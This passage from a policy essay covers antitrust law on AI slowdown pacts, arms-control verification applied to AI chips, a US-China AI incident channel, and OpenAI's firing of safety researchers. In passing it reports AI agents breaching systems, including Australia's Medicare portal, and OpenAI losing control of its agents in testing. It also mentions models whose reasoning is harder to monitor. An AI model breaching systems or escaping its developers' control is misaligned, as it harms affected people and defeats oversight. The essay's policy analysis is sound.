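Companies have had little official guidance on such details. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. According to the Mercatus Center, they opened an inquiry into new guidelines on 23 February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) was among those asking for explicit safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the agencies had issued no replacement by July, and warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains some influence over when a competitor's model can reach the market.

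In September, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern could get a meeting. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. A company can also ask the department to review a specific plan in advance. A review would reassure the company's lawyers, but it wouldn't stop states or private plaintiffs from suing.

### Whether a slowdown needs an exemption

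When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September 2026, he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations between companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the companies didn't need to wait for one. OpenAI's top lobbyist said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

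Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement, largely through public statements on the day of the essay, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The plaintiffs will have to prove that the leaders agreed to do something, not just that they publicly held similar views.

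Officials of both parties have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that request one while also lobbying for new regulations, since both could protect them from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate safety work doesn't need an exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. By October, AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

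Kanter's answer applies better to shared warnings than to a joint pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares several designs for a pause. Companies that each decide for themselves when to pause face little legal risk, because they have made no agreement. A formal agreement to pause is the riskiest design, because a court could treat it as a plain limit on output. Separate contracts with the same auditor, under which one company's failed test obliges the others to stop, are easier to defend but still resemble a joint restriction.

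Firm commitments, notices to competitors, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more credible because each company could better trust the others. These measures would also increase the legal risk, because they would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

The companies could argue that preventing a catastrophe is good for competition. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, makes this argument in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, saying that agreements to prevent one increase output. But in 1978, when engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. AI companies could reply that the engineers were protecting their fees, while a verified pause triggered by a failed test addresses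 a specific danger. A court might accept that, but a company's lawyers would be unwise to rely on it.

Existing law only partly protects competing companies from antitrust liability. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* cites the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research and limits damages for ventures that register. The Act is an awkward fit for an agreement to do less research.

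Competitors therefore don't seem to need an antitrust exemption to discuss threats and tests, but they probably need some action by Congress to agree on a binding pause. Felstead prefers a law that orders developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its competitors. The companies could ask for such a law together, since American antitrust law generally permits joint lobbying.

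A broad exemption could also make AI less safe. In 2021, the European Commission fined German carmakers about €875 million for an agreement that grew out of technical meetings on cleaner diesel engines. The companies had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond what the law required, even though they had the technology to do better. AI developers could similarly agree not to monitor their agents more closely than the rules require. Congress could guard against this by protecting only agreements that add precautions, and by requiring companies to file the terms with the Justice Department.

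## Information sharing between rival states

Unlike competing companies in the same country, rival governments have no court above them that can punish a false report. A government that reveals too much also risks greater harm than lost sales, because its rival could use the information to win an arms race or a war.

### Enough to catch a cheat, but not enough to help an enemy

A state could prove that it was keeping an arms agreement by letting inspectors look everywhere. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states rarely do this, even though arms races are expensive, because of a transparency-security tradeoff. Inspectors who search a base for banned missiles also learn where its defences are weak.

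In their model, one state could secretly build a new weapon, and another wants to stop it. Each round goes like this:

1. The monitoring state either makes an offer on whatever the two are disputing, or takes a costly action such as attacking or building more weapons of its own.
2. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and whether to accept the offer.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest in the weapon. This costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*.
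4. If it invests, the monitoring state detects this with probability *τ*, which is higher when the other state is open.
5. If the monitoring state detects cheating, or the weapon appears, the deal ends and the cheat loses its reward for complying.

Let *S* be the value that a deal saves by avoiding conflict, which is also the largest reward the monitoring state can offer. Let *G* be what the weapon would gain the cheat, compared with being caught. Leaving out a small discount for later payoffs, a state will comply if

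[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the state's expected loss from being caught, and the right side is its expected gain from trying. If *S* is 10, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and *λ* is 10%, monitoring has to catch at least 33% of attempts. If the state can build the weapon faster, so that *λ* is 20%, monitoring has to catch at least 87.5%.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, because if it reveals too much, the monitoring state will prefer to attack or arm rather than keep the deal. Suppose that happens once monitoring can catch 50% of attempts. A deal is then possible in the first case, if monitoring catches between 33% and 50% of attempts, but not in the second.

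Coe and Vaynman prove that without an upper limit on monitoring, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Distrust alone therefore can't explain why arms control fails. The amount of monitoring needed also depends on the terms of the deal. A limit of 100 nuclear warheads needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden warheads would change the balance of power much less under the limit than under the ban.

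### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected him. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discussed whether accepting the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime.

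American officials mostly took Iraq's refusals to disclose as a sign that it was hiding weapons, much as investors in Grossman and Milgrom's argument take silence as bad news. That inference is reliable only when disclosure would do the silent party little harm, and Saddam thought it might get him killed. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could monitor compliance. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and only inspections would have revealed the switch. Britain opposed inspections because its own military stocks were dangerously low. If France had seen what one British minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", it might have stopped believing Britain's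 promise to defend it.

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on nuclear missiles in 1964, but reached a similar agreement in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos easy to count. Mobile medium-range missiles were harder to see from space. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting them "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections of its own factories. The 1987 treaty on these missiles succeeded with narrower inspections, such as a sensor at one Soviet factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves are attempts to allow similar checks on AI without revealing confidential information.

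The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, according to Coe and Vaynman. That share shows how important the cases are, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the tradeoff caused, because governments had other reasons to reject limits. Germany and Japan later abandoned the naval limits even though everyone could count the ships. The missile treaty is the best evidence for the theory, because a change in the inspection procedure made agreement possible between the same two rivals within a few years. But the Soviet Union also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who was keener on arms control.

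### Why data centres are hard to inspect

Almost every military technology has civilian uses, but some are much easier to inspect than others. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) compared 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Wide use matters because inspectors of a widely used technology will see many unrelated secrets.

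| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: several kinds of monitoring have worked | Warships and aircraft: agreements rely on intelligence or limited access |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states have accepted intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

AI software is harder to monitor than the data centres it runs in. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips uses as much power as a small city, and satellites can see its cooling equipment. But an observer outside can't tell whether the chips are training a forbidden model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. Inspectors who went inside to find out might see the data of banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies. The owner can also switch the chips from one job to another quickly, whereas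 converting a shipyard takes months or years.

Two governments would therefore find it easier to limit how many chips each side has, or where it keeps them, than to limit what the chips do. Even counting chips could expose secrets, because inspectors inside a chip factory could learn manufacturing techniques that the United States and its allies are trying to keep from China. Counting finished chips as they leave the factory would reveal much less.

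To let inspectors check compliance with rules about training, each country could put its largest training runs in separate buildings with no other customers. Inspectors would then see fewer unrelated secrets, so countries would be more willing to let them in. This wouldn't help inspectors find buildings that a country hadn't declared.

### Giving secrets to an international body

A government's spies may find cheating that inspectors have missed. But if the government publishes the evidence, the cheating state may work out how the spies got it and stop them from getting more. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that an international body can ease this problem by receiving intelligence in confidence, checking it and acting on it without making it public.

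Carnegie and Carson's main case is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme from them. The agency then began to make more use of intelligence from its members and to protect it better. Carnegie and Carson found that members shared more as a result, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The fall is harder to interpret than the increase in sharing, because the Cold War was ending at the same time and because some facilities may have been hidden too well for anyone to suspect them.

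In an early case, the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency saw American satellite photographs in February 1993 of sites at Yongbyon that North Korea had not declared. The board demanded access, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The photographs helped inspectors identify where to look but did not secure access to the sites.

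Confidential evidence makes the International Atomic Energy Agency depend on the few countries with good satellites and spies, because they decide what it learns and when. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in September 2007, but the United States didn't give the agency its intelligence on the site until April 2008. By then Syria had cleared the ruins. In its investigation of Iran's past weapons work, the agency complained that some member states wouldn't let it give Iran copies of the documents it was asking Iran to explain.

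An agency can protect itself by checking the information it receives. Early in 2003, the United States gave the IAEA documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's staff soon found that the documents were forged, and its director said so publicly in March, shortly before the invasion. An international AI body would need engineers who could check whether a leaked training log was authentic or a report of a hidden data centre was true.

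Exposing a violation can do harm even when the evidence is sound and the source is safe. Research by Carnegie and Carson, cited by Coe and Vaynman, suggests that news of one state's cheating can weaken other states' reasons to comply. A body that receives intelligence about AI therefore has to consider both whether it is true and who should know.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

The IAEA also helps countries use nuclear technology for power, medicine and farming. This is part of the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most members give up nuclear weapons, accept inspections and get access to peaceful technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager (2022) consider a similar bargain for other dangerous technologies, in which the leading country shares some of its technology and a country that is behind agrees not to race.

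However, shared knowledge also helps a laggard that breaks the agreement. An example, not taken from the paper, shows why the size of the gap between leader and laggard matters. Suppose the technology is worth 100 points, a race may end in a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing, and an agreement removes that risk. Suppose also that each point of benefit the leader shares raises the laggard's chance of winning a later race by half a percentage point.

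| Laggard's chance of winning a race | Chance of disaster in a race | Least that keeps the laggard honest | Most the leader would give | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 10 points | 6 points | No |
| 25% | 20% | 33 points | 40 points | Yes |
| 45% | 20% | 60 points | 56 points | No |

A deal in which the leader shares knowledge and the laggard agrees not to race works when the gap between them is moderate. A leader that is far ahead can proceed carefully and still win without the laggard's help, so it has little reason to share. When the two are almost level, the leader would have to share so much that the laggard might as well take the knowledge and race.

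A deal would also be possible in the closest race if the chance of disaster there were 30%, because both countries would have more to lose. If the leader could share benefits without teaching the laggard anything about building its own system, a deal would be possible in all three cases.

That last condition favours sharing finished AI services, such as medical advice, rather than a model's weights or training methods. Sharing more can be risky. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. But the leader can switch off finished services, so a laggard that gave up its own programme would have to trust the leader to keep supplying them.

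### The US-China channel

The United States and China have been discussing AI risk since 2023, with long interruptions. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two governments still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Talks resumed in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

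China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under their existing trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

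Neither announcement defined "incident". As of 17 November, public statements also had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the two countries might use the channel if an AI agent broke into systems in either one. He adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

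A warning could be valuable in Chan's case, because the victim needs to know whether it is under attack. A country that attacked on purpose would also claim the attack was an accident if caught, so that explanation is weak evidence once the victim has noticed. A warning given before the victim notices anything is more believable, because it would ruin a real attack.

Suppose China thinks there is a 30% chance that an intrusion by an American AI agent is deliberate. Suppose also that the United States would give early warning of 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks. China should then lower its estimate to about 3% if it receives an early warning and raise it to about 50% if it doesn't.

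A working channel therefore makes silence more alarming, which is dangerous if a government is silent only because it doesn't know an accident has happened. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its model had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. If American developers detected accidents so slowly that the government could warn China of only 10% of them, China's estimate after hearing nothing would be about 31%, almost unchanged. Faster detection by developers would improve the channel more than a better telephone line would.

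An incident channel also works only if the right officials answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Economic officials lead the AI dialogue, and if they also staff the incident channel, they may not be the right people to call during a cyberattack.

### What has happened since September

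On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Test methods are a sensible start because a government can share many of them without revealing how its country's models scored.

Six days later, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

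Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

This promise is almost a worst case for the transparency-security tradeoff. Satellite images can't show whether an officer approved a strike, and an inspector would have to see the command systems that armed forces guard most closely. The promise may still hold if each side thinks human control is in its interest. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns in the same VOA article that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come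 to rely on AI recommendations.

Taiwan's United Daily News reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng were due to lead the next round of the dialogue on 27 November. It is unclear from public reports whether the meeting took place.

### The network of testing institutes

Friendly governments share much more than rival ones. The American and British testing institutes helped found an international network in November 2024, with members including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya, Canada and the EU. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, so the exercise put no company's secrets at risk. The institutes found that small differences in method could change a model's results, which is a good reason to practise together before an emergency.

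China isn't a member, so the network does little to help rivals verify each other's claims. Its standards could help indirectly, because if Chinese and American testers used the same published method, each could understand what the other's score meant, even without believing it.

### Checking a future agreement

Several researchers have designed ways to verify a broader agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses its AI chips, including security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. The paper also examines how to stop developers from forging training records.

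Using several methods could ease the tradeoff between transparency and security, because each can be weaker and reveal less. If six independent methods each had a 30% chance of catching a cheat, together they would have an 88% chance, just above the 87.5% needed in the more demanding case of the earlier example. But the methods may fail together, since several of them are useless at a data centre that nobody knows about. Whistleblowing is also likely to work less well in China, where exposing a secret government programme is more dangerous than in the United States.

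How much rival states must reveal to each other depends on the strictness of the rules as much as on the tools for checking compliance. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement that would put any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s under monitoring. Satellites can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but 16 fit in two servers, which could sit in an ordinary office. Inspectors would need much wider access to enforce such a low limit, and that would expose many more secrets. The institute chose a low limit because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a higher limit might soon allow the models that the agreement is meant to prevent.

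Critics doubt that the two governments would agree to anything of this kind. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center told the Los Angeles Times that formal talks with China on governing AI had almost no support among American policymakers. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He believes China is close enough to the United States in AI to think it can catch up, so it has less reason to accept limits.

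The two governments could still test verification tools before they agree on any limits. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their instruments, and two years later both countries ratified treaties limiting the size of such explosions. A similar test for AI could use an old, publicly available model and a data centre with nothing secret in it. Each side would try to cheat while the other tried to catch it, and both would learn how much the inspectors could see.

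## How unequal power limits what is shared

In most exchanges of information about AI, one side has more power than the other. A small evaluator needs OpenAI's cooperation more than OpenAI needs the evaluator's, and an engineer has more to lose from a quarrel with her employer than the employer has. A strong party can refuse to share because it does well enough without a deal, while a weak party may hold back evidence because the other side could use that evidence against it. The United States and China are more equal, since each would lose about as much as the other by refusing a joint test of inspection tools.

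### When proof costs more than it earns

James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states fight over things they could simply divide. In one example, two sides can split $100, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each at least $31. Fearon argued that ignorance alone can't explain why they fight, because they could tell each other what they know. They also need a reason to misrepresent what they know, or to doubt that the other will keep a bargain.

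Suppose A and B are dividing 100 points. They can fight over all 100, but each loses 10 points if they do. A would win 70% of the time if strong and 30% if weak, and B thinks the two are equally likely. A strong A therefore expects 60 points from fighting, and a weak A expects 20. B can make only one offer. If B offers 60, A always accepts and B keeps 40. If B offers 20, a weak A accepts and B keeps 80, but a strong A fights and B gets 20 on average. Offering 20 therefore gives B an average of 50, which is more than the 40 from the higher offer, so B offers 20 and they fight half the time.

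A strong A can't prevent the fight by saying it is strong, because a weak A would say the same. Proof would prevent it, since B would then offer A 60 and keep 40, rather than fight and get 20. But suppose the proof also teaches B how to defend itself, which cuts A's chance of winning to 60%. Fighting is then worth only 50 to A, so B need offer only 50. A does better to stay silent and fight, which is worth 60 to it.

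Part of the problem is that only B can make an offer. If the two instead split equally what they saved by not fighting, A would get 60 even after the leak, and more if B learned less from the proof. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases where one side, once it learns the other's secret, can leave the other with only the minimum it would accept. The side with the secret may then be worse off than if it could not prove anything.

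B could restore disclosure by promising beforehand to pay at least 60 for proof of strength. This would also raise B's average payoff from 50 to 60. However, after seeing the proof B would rather pay 50, so the promise has to be hard to break. If B promised 65, A should disclose only if it thought B was at least two-thirds likely to keep its promise.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, prove a general version of this. Each party chooses a binding device, such as a computer program, that decides what to reveal and what to do based on everyone else's device. A could choose one that proves its strength only if B's device will pay 60. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that such devices can support any achievable outcome in which each party expects at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst. That includes every outcome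 that wastes nothing. The proof assumes that:

- parties can withhold evidence but not fake it
- their devices bind them and can respond to one another
- the others can punish anyone who departs from the plan, while keeping their own secrets from that party
- everyone can see a shared random signal, which they use to coordinate.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current institution or AI system meets these conditions. Their result also doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. A party that does well without an agreement can still insist on most of the gains, and a party that can't punish anyone may have to accept very little.

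### Developers and regulators

A developer designs the systems that record what its models do, keeps the logs, and employs many of the people who can interpret them. It can usually pay those people more than a government office can, so an official who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to ask it easy questions. Officials who want to ask harder questions may not know which logs exist.

California's dispute with OpenAI shows how much a developer can hold back. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September 2026, served a subpoena later that month and sued on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint, which says OpenAI supplied public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Bonta's office says OpenAI has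 admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI says it has been transparent and will keep working with the office.

OpenAI's position resembles A's. Its full records might show that it responded responsibly, but they could also help Bonta win his case. A subpoena gives the state more leverage than a request, but enforcing it against a reluctant company takes time. The company also still knows better than the state what is missing.

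The state also depends on the industry's money. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. This helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. That dependence gives other officials a reason to hesitate, although it didn't stop Bonta from suing.

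### Developers and evaluators

An evaluator without legal rights has to accept whatever access a developer offers or go without. Suppose the evaluator values a full inspection at 10 points, a limited one at 4 and none at 0. The developer can offer the limited inspection and expect the evaluator to accept. If a law entitled the evaluator to an inspection worth 7, the developer would have to offer one worth at least 7.

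More funding only partly reduces an evaluator's dependence on developers. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. METR can therefore survive without developers' fees, but it still can't study an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

Evaluators also rely on developers' employees to tell them where to look. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, was one of these employees during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI fired him about a month after METR published its report.

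### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers. One of the newspaper's reporters then identified them as Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had promoted "pacing" AI development so that safety research could keep up.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the Journal's later investigation, republished by Hindustan Times, describes what led to the dismissals. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set Signal messages to disappear. A week later,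 OpenAI called the researchers into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

According to Balesni, investigators suspected that the leaker was Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Greenblatt denies giving the publication any confidential information. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

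All three researchers deny passing confidential information to outsiders and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. In a post published in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, although she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

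OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns. In a statement on 9 October, it said the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach went beyond what they had described (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

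Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. It may have good legal reasons not to, and companies need to be able to dismiss people who leak their designs. But the dispute also shows that a safety warning can be hard to separate from a trade secret. Whether people can read a model's reasoning depends partly on the model's architecture, which is among a developer's most valuable secrets. Anthropic tells its staff not to share model architectures with METR.

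The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because they don't know exactly what to avoid. Suppose an Alder engineer would lose $2 million in shares if the company fired her. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that a candid answer to an evaluator would get her fired, answering costs her $100,000 on average. Clear rules could remove most of that cost. The three researchers asked for such rules in a letter to OpenAI's leaders. They also asked the company to keep its promises on outside evaluators and preserve its ability to monitor models.

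OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. OpenAI gave stronger evidence that it meant it on 16 November, when it named METR as one of its new assessors. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to cut METR off, and it did not. But METR's access was narrower than METR had proposed, and outsiders can't see whether employees now tell evaluators less.

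### What whistleblower law protects

In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case to show a gap in ordinary whistleblower laws. These laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the AI risks that employees worry about aren't illegal.

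California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing a covered employee for reporting a reasonable belief that the developer is breaking SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

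The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. A product engineer who discovered a hidden danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality. SB 53 also doesn't cover disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR, so it would offer little help to a safety researcher fired only for speaking to them.

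The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff, though it would probably do little for an engineer employed in San Francisco. Since August 2026 it has protected those who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has a confidential channel for them. Workers can go straight to the authorities, but going public is usually protected only if the authorities have failed to act, or if there is an imminent danger to the public or a risk of retaliation. If a worker shows that they suffered harm after making a report, the employer has to prove that it had another good reason for its actions. The directive only covers breaches of EU law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may be a breach.

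The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would fill more of the gap in American whistleblower protection. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, and would protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). For now, OpenAI's employees depend partly on the company's goodwill. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

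Proving why a company fired someone is hard even under a good law. Requiring the employer to justify the firing helps, but the employer still holds most of the records.

### Home states and the countries their companies affect

A developer's home government can question its executives, demand its records and decide what to tell other countries, which may have to wait to be told. Australia, for example, did not learn that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal until OpenAI notified it 84 days later. Neither OpenAI nor the US government needed Australia's permission to keep testing.

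How much an affected country learns from AI developers depends partly on what it can withhold from them. The EU can threaten to exclude a developer from a market of about 450 million people, so developers have good reason to answer its questions. A small country that banned a model might harm itself more than it harmed the developer. It could bargain jointly with other countries, much as EU members do, or rely on a friendly government with better access.

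A leading AI company's home government may have little reason to help other states get information about the company's model. A warning about a weakness in the model could damage the company, and sharing the details could help a rival state. Developers may also lobby against foreign inspections. *The Closing Window* lists company influence as one factor that could make states more likely to refuse international verification, but describes that influence as reversible.

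Disclosure also can't solve Fearon's other problem, that a state may be unable to promise credibly how it will behave once it is stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this problem in particular could lead to a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Even if a government proved that its new system was safe and under control, its rivals could still fear what it would do with the system. They might even learn from the proof how little time they had left to stop it.

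### When a government gains too much power over a company

A government can also misuse what a developer tells it. It could punish the most candid company, favour a political ally or take control of a valuable model. Suppose Alder is worth $100 billion, and proving its newest model's capabilities would create a 1% chance that the government took over the company and paid only half its value. Alder's expected loss would be $500 million, which is 500 times California's maximum fine for a violation of SB 53.

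OpenAI says Bonta's lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Bonta's office relies partly on OpenAI's own admissions, so other developers may conclude they should admit less. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how strictly it controlled its tests, and a promise never to use disclosures in court would protect companies that had lied as well as those that had been open.

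Favouritism is harder to detect than a lawsuit. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, over suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the department handed the case to the Justice Department. A spokesman said it had followed proper procedure. In November, President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, which it did. This doesn't prove that Nvidia got special treatment in the investigation, but a company without such political support might doubt that officials would treat its disclosures equally.

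Control of government also changes. Lau and colleagues report that the incoming Democratic majorities in Congress plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas they will issue. A company that shares information in confidence with one set of officials therefore has to consider who might read it later.

### How large companies shape the rules

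Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or its rules come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. Reporting rules are vulnerable to capture because officials need the largest developers' advice on what to ask for. Those developers may resist the duties that would expose them most, or support duties that their smaller competitors can't afford to meet.

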